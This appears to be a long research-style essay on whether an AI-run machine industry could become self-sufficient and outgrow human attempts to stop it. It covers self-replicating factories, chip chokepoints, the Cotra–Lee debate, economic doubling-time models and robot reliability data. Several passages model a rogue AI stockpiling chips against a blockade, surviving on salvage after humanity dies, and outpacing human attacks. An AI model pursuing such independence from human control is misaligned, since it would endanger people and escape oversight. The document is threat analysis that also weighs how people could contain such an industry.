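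Later designs start smaller. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* proposes a 10-tonne seed that would grow to 100 tonnes before copying itself. In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2012) propose landing 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years. The first equipment couldn't fully replicate itself, but they expect closure to rise as the industry develops. They project a final industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. These masses differ by a factor of more than 250, so the result depends mostly on the model's assumptions.

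### A probe that brings its own chips

Borgue and Hein had a more modest goal than the NASA team. They asked how much of itself a small spacecraft could copy with technology that was available in 2020 or would be soon. Their probe would collect material from asteroids, turn it into a clay of metal powder and binder, print parts from the clay, and assemble them with a robotic arm.

The probe would print its own frames, brackets, antennas and mechanical parts. Computers, sensors, radios, solar cells, lasers and wiring would come from Earth, and the first probe would carry spare sets for its descendants. Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could replicate about 70 percent of its mass, or 47 of 70 kilograms. This looks slightly high, because the 47 kilograms match the full weight of the printer and the mining equipment plus 2 kilograms of structure, even though Borgue and Hein list the wiring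 and the electrical parts of the motors as coming from Earth.

They say that replication stops when the spare sets run out. They also name the limited AI of the time as a main obstacle, and leave some of the navigation to people on Earth. That part of their assessment has probably aged the most, because software has changed a great deal since 2020, but better software would not let the probe print a microchip.

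### Why the last few percent matter

A large industry can depend on a small import. Suppose 1,000 robots weigh 100 kilograms each. Their industry makes 95 percent of each new robot by weight and imports the remaining 5 kilograms, all of it chips and electronics. It has 5 tonnes of these parts in stock when an enemy cuts off the supply.

The store is enough for 1,000 more robots, so the population can double once. After that the industry may have plenty of steel, motors and electricity, but it can't finish another robot. Now suppose that better engineering reduces the import to 100 grams per robot, for a closure of 99.9 percent. The same store is enough for 50,000 robots, and the population can double between five and six times before it stops. In general,

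number of further robots = imported parts in store ÷ imported parts per robot.

Growth has a limit if each robot needs any imported parts. Once growth stops, the population shrinks as robots fail. If 20 percent of the robots fail every year and their chips are lost with them, half the population is gone after about three years. The machines could slow this decline by moving chips from broken robots into new ones.

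Chips would usually be the import because the equipment that makes them is so much heavier than the chips. Freitas and Merkle describe a chip-making machine of several tons whose output weighs a few ounces, a ratio of about 35,000 to one. A small settlement would have to build a great deal of equipment to replace a small weight of imports. But chips are also light enough to stockpile easily. The 5 tonnes in the example would fit on one lorry, and an AI that expected a blockade could collect several years' supply in advance. Cutting off the supply of chips might therefore be effective against a machine industry, but it would probably work slowly. How easily an opponent could do it depends on how many factories make chips.

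Full closure is certainly possible on a large enough scale. Freitas and Merkle point out that all the factories in the United States can evidently make more factories. They also mention Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and turned out finished cars. Both examples relied on human workers, so neither shows that machines could achieve closure alone. Making cars, as River Rouge did, is also much easier than making another complex like it.

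### What a paper design cannot prove

A design on paper can answer the objection that self-replication is impossible in principle, and it can show that the soil contains the right elements and that sunlight provides enough power. The NASA team argued only that a factory could plausibly make all its own parts. To prove it, they would have had to list every part, down to the screws and washers, and show that the factory could produce each one.

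The team distinguished between making every kind of part, making enough of each, and making them fast enough. Designs on paper are a poor guide to speed because they don't show how often a machine will jam. Filling one gap also tends to create others, as the team acknowledged, because the machine added to fill it needs parts of its own. Errors may also build up if worn tools make slightly worse tools.

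The team proposed a three-stage laboratory programme, described by Freitas and Merkle, that could have tested some of this. A computer with robot arms would first assemble a copy of itself from ready-made sections. It would then do the same from individual chips, motors and gears, and finally build the machines that make those parts. Frosch had said in 1979 that the necessary development might take "a decade or so". He left NASA when the administration changed in 1981, and the agency did not fund the plan.

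The lunar designs also assume that nobody is trying to stop the factory. A machine civilisation at war would need spare capacity, repair crews and some form of defence, and it would have to reproduce these as well.

### The knowledge that isn't on the tape

Von Neumann's constructor needs a complete description of whatever it builds. In the chip industry, much of that description exists only as tacit knowledge. In a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from producing a particular fault.

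Cotra answers that automating this work would be profitable, so companies would already have trained AI systems to do it. That only helps an AI that waits until the training is done. She also suggests that the systems might learn well enough to start from textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. That could help an AI that turns against humanity earlier, but it would have to finish learning before its existing chips wear out.

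Lee suspects that most of the routine work in a chip factory is already automated. People are there because machines sometimes break, and somebody with very specific knowledge has to be on the night shift to fix them. If he is right, the work left for AI to take over is the least predictable part of the job.

The interviewer, Clara Collier, raised the related difficulty that chip factories may be worth automating but depend on thousands of suppliers, many of which would be much less profitable to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to automate these suppliers. She compares this with intellectual work, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, and then language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on a very broad range of text. Physical work might follow the same pattern, though there is no existing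 record of human movement for robots to learn from that is as large as the text used to train language models.

### Hands, repair and the people who remain

Cotra and Lee also disagree about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra says that manufacturers are already producing thousands or tens of thousands of them, and she suspects that poor control software is the main limitation. If she is right, better AI could make existing bodies useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate as well. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. He says that dancing is relatively easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard.

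Collier raised an argument, which she attributes to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that robots lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so there is little good data to train them on. Some people reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to make up for the weaknesses of cameras. Lee concedes that hands may not be decisive, because cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

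Lee worries more about reliability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether one should simply extrapolate the trend once robots were as capable as people and their production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that production and cost become quite predictable at that stage, but he doubts that reliability does. He says that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. He expects that building between 100 million and a billion affordable robots will take another 10 to 20 years after a working prototype exists. Measurements of how long current robots run between failures would help settle this part of the argument.

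Cotra estimates that an AI population would still need a few thousand people, while Lee estimates tens of millions, because they expect different kinds of automation. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of a job and a person to do the rest, with companies then scaling up this combination of machines and people. The number of people may then hardly fall. If machines take over 99 percent of the work in an industry and its output grows a hundredfold, it needs as many workers as before. Cotra's lower estimate requires robots that can also do the remaining tasks.

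This helps to explain why Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee's median is 50 years. Lee bases his forecast on his reporting about robots, and Cotra bases hers on the assumption that general AI ability will improve greatly while the physical side progresses at the same time, but neither derives the forecast from a model.

Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would want to see graphs of improvement in robot hands and of humanoid production, and to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. Lee would bring his forward if the number of humanoids rose quickly, even if they weren't very good. He treats humanoids as the best indicator because a factory that buys only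 specialised robots probably still plans to employ people. Cotra would also count any automation along the chain from power plants to chips as evidence.

### Living off salvage

An AI might not need an industry straight away. Suppose every human has died and one AI remains. It has roughly human-level ability, runs on a single chip with a solar panel, and controls two simple robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each working chip and panel together run another copy of the AI. The robots build more robots from scrap, and when one breaks, another repairs it. The group would have years to learn how to make new parts.

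What such equipment can do gives the argument some support. Solar panels can last for 30 years. For about $20,000, students have built fingerless robots that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. The machines also wouldn't have to recreate today's chip industry, which developed to make chips cheaply rather than simply. They could, for example, draw circuits with beams of electrons. This is far too slow for today's manufacturers, but the equipment is much easier to build, and an AI that didn't have to serve customers could make up for the slow speed by filling warehouses with it. The AI would still need very pure silicon, chemicals and a reliable source of power.

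The main objection is that the salvaged equipment would wear out first. Without staff, the power grid would probably fail within days, and generators would break down within weeks or months. This is a serious problem for an AI in a large data centre, but much less so for one that runs on separate solar panels, provided the robots can rewire the many home systems that switch off when the grid fails.

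Chips would outlast much of the other equipment. If the machines salvaged a million chips and lost 15 percent a year, roughly the rate in ordinary use, about 39,000 would still work after 20 years. With careful handling and losses of 5 percent a year, about 360,000 would. Robots would be a bigger problem, because joints, batteries and bearings wear out quickly, and a robot that can cook a meal can't necessarily rebuild a gearbox. Some sceptics guess that recovery from such a start would take centuries, since the machines would have little computing power and the most accessible ores are gone. But scrap metal is easier to use than ore, and an AI with no enemies would not need to recover quickly.

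The argument's weakest assumption is that a human-level AI can run on one salvaged chip. Today's most capable systems need many chips with fast connections between them, and a few robots would find it much harder to keep such a cluster running. The scenario also starts after all the humans have died. In a war, survivors would want the same panels and batteries, and they would destroy any robots they found collecting them.

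## Economic models of how fast machines could multiply

The NASA team assumed that its lunar factory could copy itself in a year. Later writers have tried to estimate the time from the accounts of real industries. They assume that AI systems can do any job a person can do, with robots handling the physical work, and ask how long the existing stock of machines would take to double itself. A doubling time of a year or two would produce an industrial explosion, meaning rapid compound growth of physical production once machines can build the machines that replace workers. These models estimate what could happen after robots become good enough, but they don't predict when that will be, so they can't settle the argument between Cotra and Lee.

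### Two quick estimates

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar calculate the doubling time of a robot workforce in two ways. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, labels the note as rough.

The first way compares what factories add with what they are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion turns out $1 billion of new equipment a year, it can double its stock of equipment in a year. So

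doubling time = value of the physical capital ÷ value added per year.

The note prints this ratio upside down but calculates it correctly. For American manufacturing in 2022, it gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which keeps the US national accounts. Both figures must be in trillions, because about 13 million Americans work in manufacturing and $2.6 billion would be only $200 of value added per worker for the year. The error doesn't affect the result, since both figures are wrong by the same factor, and 5.4 ÷ 2.6 is about two years.

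Forethought gets from two years to one by assuming that very capable AI managers would make the factories two to four times as productive. It also reckons that replacing human labour with robots would add costs, but that running the factories day and night would more than make up for them. Better management accounts for most of the shortening, but the size of that gain is a guess. Another weakness of the method is that factories can't reproduce by themselves. They need mines, power plants and builders, whose capital would have to double too.

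The second way treats a robot as an investment. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that never stopped would do three times as much work, and Forethought doubles this because AI would make it as productive as the best human workers. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought thinks five months is too short. A robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the robots had to double in one year, each year's output would have to cover the cost of a whole new factory, and this part of the price would be ten times as high. Building the factories in weeks would also be very expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to one to two years. Forethought then lowers it to about one year by assuming that AI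 would replace engineers and managers who might account for half the cost of a robot.

But wages are a poor guide to how fast robots could replicate themselves. A robot can earn $240,000 a year only while workers are scarce, and after several doublings another robot's work would sell for much less. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first. Its main text puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years".

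Historical growth has been slower. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, but a much larger economy supplied the materials, factories and workers. They show that manufacturers can quickly expand production of one popular product, which is easier than expanding production of everything at once.

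Forethought also expects robot production to speed up, because manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Judging by other industries, it thinks the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, as in the economy as a whole, and the first doubling took a year. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. Thirteen doublings would then take less than six years. By the same calculation, a thousand doublings would also take less than six years, which is absurd, so the pattern would have to break early on.

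### What an input-output table can add

A better estimate has to include the suppliers, and Damon Binder tries to include all of them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, who has a doctorate in physics and works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, relies mainly on the US input-output table, the official record of what each industry buys from the others.

The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, record how many dollars' worth of electricity, ore and machining go into the aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis then takes years to assemble the results, so the latest detailed table describes 2017. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States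 would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

An economy with only two industries is enough to show how a growth rate follows from such a table. Suppose that identical machines do all the work:

- A machine in the steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in the machine works builds one new machine a year, which takes 2 tonnes of steel.
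- One machine in ten wears out every year.

If there are 300 machines, the best arrangement is 100 in the steelworks and 200 in the machine works. The steelworks make 400 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for 200 new machines. Thirty old machines wear out a year, so the stock grows at a rate of 170 a year, or 57 percent. If each new machine starts work as soon as it leaves the factory, the stock doubles in about 1.2 years.

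Any other arrangement is slower. If only 30 machines worked in the steelworks, they would make 120 tonnes of steel, enough for 60 new machines, and most of the machine works would stand idle.

John von Neumann, who also devised the self-copying machine, worked out how to find the fastest steady growth for any number of industries. At this rate, *g*, the output of every industry is just enough to cover what the other industries use up, what wears out, and what the next round of growth needs:

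x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. *A* holds the materials used up per unit of output, *D* the equipment that wears out, and *B* the equipment each industry must own. In the example, building one machine a year occupies one machine in the machine works and half a machine in the steelworks. That output must cover wear and growth on a stock of 1.5 machines, so 1 = (0.1 + *g*) × 1.5, and *g* is again 57 percent.

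Binder describes a table of 402 industries, but his calculation uses 398. The equation needs a square table, with the same categories in its rows and columns, and the government classifies products and industries slightly differently. Only 398 of its product categories also appear as industries. Leaving out the few that don't match makes no important difference.

The calculation treats the robots and chips that replace workers as extra goods that the economy has to make. They are a small part of the total, and Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not slow growth by much. He estimates that a $30,000 robot could replace enough $30-an-hour labour to pay for itself in six weeks. The economy still takes about a year to double, because the robots need factories to work in, and the factories need steel and electricity.

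### Binder's results

| What the automated economy does | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Puts all its output into growth | About one year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under two years |
| Puts half its output into growth | 20 months |
| Does without fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |

Today's economy grows much more slowly, mainly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Building many more factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. If machines could also make the workers, this limit would disappear, and output could be reinvested in growth. Binder assumes no new science or technology beyond the automation itself.

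The cases in the table are separate, and combining them would lengthen the doubling time. If an economy without fossil fuels took two years to double while reinvesting everything, it would take around four if it reinvested half. A machine civilisation with no human consumers to supply could reinvest almost everything, but a war would divert some output to weapons and repairs.

Binder thinks his figure is too cautious in one respect, because American production methods in 2017 were suited to human workers at human wages. A car factory without people needs no canteen or car park and could run all night. The estimate is similar for other advanced economies, so it doesn't depend on something peculiar to American industry.

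The estimate depends on averages. The table groups all semiconductors into one industry, from cheap, simple chips to the most advanced ones. If one kind of advanced chip or chip-making machine were much harder to multiply than the rest, the table would not show it. In the NASA design, too, the last few percent of closure caused most of the difficulty.

The method also assumes that an industry a thousandth the size needs a thousandth of every input, but real chip factories and steelworks aren't that small. A doubling time of one year may therefore be realistic for the automated economy of a large country but far too short for an AI with a few buildings. Even at the faster rate, Turchin's hidden industry would need about ten years rather than one.

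### Starting from today's economy

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The present economy is more like the badly arranged steelworks. It has plenty of shops and offices but few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to make them.

Binder models the change with a simpler, 71-industry version of the table. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in two more. He expects it to grow relatively slowly because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Meanwhile, the price of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machinery and construction workers, and factories might well employ more people than before.

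The machines would be easiest to stop in these first years, because they would still share factories, power plants and repair crews with people, and a conflict would interrupt the investment assumed in the model.

The boom might start before there are many robots. Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a doubling of individual workers' productivity, a tripling of firms' productivity and a doubling of the number of manual workers as people leave office jobs, then rounds the result down from 12. The figure for firms assumes that AI could bring the average company up to the level of the best ones, which seems optimistic, since some companies do well because of their location or their customers. The increase would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work and their number barely grows.

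### Tasks that machines can't do

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti make the best-developed case for slower growth. They treat production as a chain of essential tasks. The tasks that only people can do are the weak links, and they hold back total output however good machines become at the others.

The important number in Jones and Tonetti's model is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks are like left and right shoes, and a surplus of one is useless without the other. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task means unlimited output overall. They set σ to 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive machines in half of all paid work, about a third of the economy by value, would raise total output by only 18 percent.

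They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation in American business, yearly growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can't actually become infinite, but growth explodes even in this model once the last weak links are gone. Ten percent growth would double the economy in about seven years, which is still far slower than Binder's estimate.

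Jones and Tonetti, who call part of their method "heroic", asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each period. They then estimated how much faster machines have improved than people at these tasks. For American business as a whole, the gap is at least 3.6 percentage points a year, but it falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported. The dates depend on these estimates, but the weak-link idea doesn't.

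Binder replies that the workers freed from automated tasks could move to the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more of them, and by then somebody would probably have automated the last tasks as well. Jones and Tonetti seem at first to contradict this. In their model, making 95 percent of tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by

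20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6 when σ is 0.3.

This is the gain if the remaining workers do no more than before. If people had been doing all the tasks and could all move to the last 5 percent, the same model would multiply output by a further 20. So the two sides agree more than they seem to about the size of the jump. They differ over what happens next, because Jones and Tonetti allow that some tasks may never be automated. Growth would then fall to 0.5 percent a year, their figure for how fast people get better at those tasks.

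It also matters which tasks these are. Jones and Tonetti mention looking after a confused patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. A machine industry that only had to reproduce itself could do without nearly all of these, but it would still need electrical work. Binder likewise says that his growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters.

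Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, goes further, arguing that σ stops mattering once robots can do general labour as well as a typical person, because the remaining weak links will be things such as energy. The blogger expects such robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The claim about σ is sound as far as human labour is concerned. The date for the robots is much less secure, because it rests on two assumptions that Lee would reject: that AI's rapid progress on computer tasks will extend to physical work, and that the remaining hardware problems are fairly ordinary engineering.

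In a conflict, people who still did one essential task in 20 could stop even a very large industry by walking out.

### Slow adoption, regulation and raw materials

New technologies usually take years to spread, which could delay an industrial explosion. Binder answers that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that businesses have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. This reply is fair if the question is whether an industrial explosion could ever happen, but a five-year delay would matter more to people using that time to determine the AI's goals.

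Governments could also forbid it. Binder thinks that some would slow it down but that a lasting ban would be very hard to maintain, because places that allowed the robots would become much richer and better armed than those that refused. Forethought's summary of an interview with him also cites competition as the reason that holding back growth would be unstable. This argument is about incentives, but governments sometimes cooperate against their short-term interests, particularly when they are frightened, so it is most convincing while the robots still look harmless.

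That interview appears in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That seems right, because the input-output table can show how fast an automated industry could grow if its owners wanted it to, but not what the owners will want.

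Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output in Binder's automated economy, so it could become several times as expensive without slowing growth very much. Copper miners now dig ore with about 0.5 percent copper, compared with roughly 2 percent in 1900, and they would have to move more rock for each tonne of metal as the better deposits ran out. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Copper was a much bigger problem for the lunar factory, which had to extract it from ordinary soil, whereas a factory on Earth can use ores in which the metal is already concentrated.

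An economy several times the present size would exhaust the cheap oil reserves, but coal and gas would last much longer. Binder instead assumes a switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, which gives the doubling time of nearly two years. He assumes this because of the climate, and an AI that did not need a stable climate might keep burning coal.

### People and robots

Humans reproduce slowly by comparison. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the world's population at about 8.2 billion, growing at a little under 0.9 percent a year. At that rate it would double in about 80 years, but the UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Children also take many years to become old enough to fight, so in a decade-long war, nearly everyone who fought on the human side would have been born before it began.

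One million robots that doubled in number every year would reach about 8.2 billion, roughly the present human population, after 13 years, since 2¹³ is 8,192. If they doubled every two years, they would take 26 years.

This is not a forecast. At $30,000 each, 8.2 billion robots would cost about $246 trillion, roughly twice the world's current annual output. The number of robots could keep doubling only if mines, power plants and factories grew with it, and the present economy would limit that growth at the start. The figures also don't measure how well a robot fights.

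The comparison also leaves out the machines on the human side. People who still controlled automated factories could multiply robots too, and a head start would matter a lot. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. Suppose a rogue AI controlled 1 percent of the world's automated industry and doubled it every year, while humans controlled the other 99 percent and doubled it every two years. The AI would still need about 13 years to catch up.

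### Growth against losses

If *N*₀ machines start out with a doubling time of *T* years, and attacks remove them at a steady rate *d*, the number left after *t* years is

N(t) = N₀·exp((g − d)t), where g = ln 2 / T.

Binder's growth rates already allow for ordinary wear, so *d* needs to cover only the extra losses from attacks. Growth stops when *d* equals *g*. The easiest way to picture such a rate is to ask what share of a stock it would destroy in a year if nobody replaced anything:

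| Doubling time without attacks | Yearly loss that stops growth |
|---|---|
| Five weeks | More than 99.9 percent |
| One year | 50 percent |
| Two years | 29 percent |
| Four years | 16 percent |
| Six years | 11 percent |

An industry that doubled every year could therefore lose half its machines annually without shrinking. The six-year row matches the time the world's robots most recently took to double, and the five-week row matches the speed that Turchin's plan would require. Containing the machines by destroying them one at a time would be fairly easy at the six-year rate but practically impossible at the five-week rate.

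Smaller losses would still slow growth. If attacks destroyed 29 percent of the machines each year, a population that would otherwise double every year would double every two years. It would then take 26 years instead of 13 to grow from a million to 8.2 billion.

The formula assumes that attackers keep destroying the same share of a growing stock, which means destroying more machines every year than an army with a fixed supply of weapons could. Suppose an army can destroy 500,000 robots a year, and the robots double yearly. If there are fewer than about 720,000 robots when the attacks begin, the army will eventually wipe them out. If there are a million, they will outgrow the attacks and pass 9 million after five years, so a short delay in attacking can decide the outcome.

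By the same calculation, about 70 million extra deaths a year, less than 1 percent of the population, would be enough to stop human population growth.

### When one part is scarce

The losses considered so far fall evenly on the whole industry. Attackers would need to destroy much less if every new machine required a part that was hard to make.

Production of one essential component might grow slowly. Suppose that most of the industry could double every year, but the plants that make this component could double only every four years. Once the stored components run out, the number of new robots can grow no faster than the supply of components. Losses of 16 percent a year would then stop growth, compared with 50 percent if the whole industry could double every year.

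Attackers could also concentrate on plants that make an essential part. An industry that each year builds new machines equal to 80 percent of its stock and loses 10 percent to wear would double in about a year. To stop that growth by destroying machines at random, attackers would have to remove about half the stock every year. If every new machine needed a part made in plants that hold 2 percent of the industry's capital, attackers could instead keep seven-eighths of those plants, or 1.75 percent of the industry's capital, out of action. The remaining plants would supply only enough parts to replace worn-out machines.

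In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because breaking a single link can do great damage. He means attacks on human society, such as hacking the financial system. A machine civilisation would also have weak links, and people would have the same reason to look for them.

The machines could prepare for this by storing the part. A year's supply at the current rate of production would keep assembly going for about nine months after all the special plants were lost, because production would keep rising. The machines could also build twice as many of these plants as they needed, which would tie up only another 2 percent of their capital. The spare plants would protect them well if a destroyed one took a few months to replace, but if it took several years, an enemy that could find the plants would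 have time to destroy the spares too.

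## Measurements of human and robot endurance, energy use and cost

In the economic models, robots can work day and night for years. Existing robots fall far short of this, mainly because they stop too often, not because they use too much energy. Since 2025, researchers, robot makers and market analysts have published enough data for a rough comparison with people, although many of the figures come from companies that sell robots.

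### Energy for a day's work

An adult who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses about 116 watts on average, including about 20 for the brain. A small humanoid robot uses a similar amount to stand still. In *Stay Seated*, Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026) measured 111 watts for a standing Unitree G1, a child-sized Chinese humanoid. At that rate its 421-watt-hour battery would last about 3.8 hours, though they extrapolated this from a single 60-second trial. The paper is mainly about teaching the robot to push itself around on an office chair, because a standing humanoid's motors must constantly support its weight.

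Walking takes more. In *X2-N* (2026), engineers measured the battery power of a 30.7-kilogram humanoid that can walk on its feet or roll on wheels in its legs. It drew 74 watts standing, about 173 walking and 111 rolling. They commanded a speed of one metre per second in both cases, but their energy figures imply that the robot walked at only about 0.35 metres per second and rolled at about 1.1. A fairer comparison is the cost of transport:

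cost of transport = energy used ÷ (weight × distance).

The robot's cost of transport was 1.65 for walking and 0.32 for rolling. A person walking at a normal pace has a cost of transport of about 0.3, so the robot rolled about as efficiently as a person walks, but it needed five times as much energy to walk the same distance. If the G1's power rose in the same proportion when it walked, its battery would last about 1.6 hours. Unitree lists a battery life of about two hours. Fortune (2024) reported that many humanoids could work for four or five hours per charge, which probably included a lot of standing.

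People walk efficiently partly because their tendons store and return energy like springs. *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) compares a simulated human body with a simulated humanoid and finds the largest gaps in efficiency in movements such as jumping, squatting and walking in place. The simulation leaves out the forces between the feet and the ground, so it is better evidence for the role of tendons than for the size of the gap.

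Some published figures for humanoids are much higher than this because they are power supply ratings, which have to cover peak demand. *ToddlerBot* (2025), which describes a small research robot, mentions that power supplies for full-size humanoids often exceed 2 kilowatts. The small robot's own motors need an estimated 60 watts for walking, but the suggested supply is 300 watts.

People have a much bigger advantage in storing energy. A fully charged G1 carries about as much energy as 100 grams of uncooked rice. A kilogram of dry food provides several times as much work as a kilogram of battery, even though muscles turn only about a quarter of the energy in food into movement and electric motors are far more efficient. An adult with 10 kilograms of spare fat also carries about a month's energy, though nobody lasts more than a few days without water.

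A robot's low energy use would be an advantage if the grid failed. A G1 that stood all day would use about 2.7 kilowatt-hours, which two ordinary rooftop solar panels could supply in a sunny place. The factories and data centres that support the robots would be much harder to keep running.

### How often robots need help

Figure, an American robot company, had its humanoids load sheet metal at a BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, during an 11-month deployment. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, placed more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. They had to place three parts per cycle, to within 5 millimetres. Figure's targets were a cycle of 84 seconds, more than 99 percent correct placement in each shift, and no human interventions.

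Assembly Magazine notes that Figure shared no data on how well the robots met these targets, but the published totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which should have taken 700 hours at 84 seconds each. The robots ran for about 150 seconds per cycle. Some of the difference may have been waiting or testing, so this doesn't prove that they were slow.

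Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number, and says the forearm failed most often. The forearm packs motors, wiring and electronics into a small space where heat builds up. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model and then began retiring its entire fleet of the old robots. The trial is good evidence that humanoids can do one repetitive job for months with engineers nearby, but it doesn't give a time between failures.

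Figure later livestreamed its robots sorting packages. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that they handled over 22,000 packages in one run of more than 17 hours, or roughly one every three seconds, but notes that these results come from the company's own livestream. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* describes visible mistakes, including packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt. Three robots took part, so the length of the broadcast doesn't show how long any one of them could work. They also did only a small part of a sorting centre's work. Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) warns that robot videos in general rarely show whether a machine can repeat a task reliably.

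In a more open test, *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) had four publicly available AI models use a robot arm to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. A person did the same job by controlling the arm remotely. The tests measured speed, dropped items and safety stops, and the best model was about seven times slower than the person.

Because the person used the same arm and gripper, the difference must come mainly from control. This supports Cotra's suspicion that software holds robots back more than hardware does, at least for simple picking. Binder similarly points out that people who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

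*Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a slide presentation of the same benchmark, reports that the best model reached only 5 percent of human throughput, which would make it 20 times slower than a person. The slides may use a faster human baseline, such as a person working with bare hands. They also report that a person had to help about every four minutes.

Robots that need rescuing every four minutes are far from able to operate without people. Suppose that each rescue takes a person one minute. A robot working at a seventh of human speed would need seven minutes for a rescue that keeps another robot going for only four, so a group of such robots would fall further and further behind on its own rescues. But if better models let robots work at human speed and go four hours between rescues, one robot could look after more than 200 others.

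A war would change almost every condition of these tests. The X2-N engineers worked on a flat indoor floor with an overhead safety crane, and BMW's robots had a fixed station, identical parts and mains power. Mud, rain and dust would make the same machines fail more often, and more would be lost in combat. Some military jobs, however, demand much less endurance than a ten-hour factory shift. A drone, for example, may only have to fly once for twenty minutes. Factory reliability therefore matters most for the machines that mine, build and repair.

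### How many humanoids exist, and what they cost

The highest estimate of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 is more than 50% above the lowest. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports three estimates. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and its competitor Counterpoint more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000.

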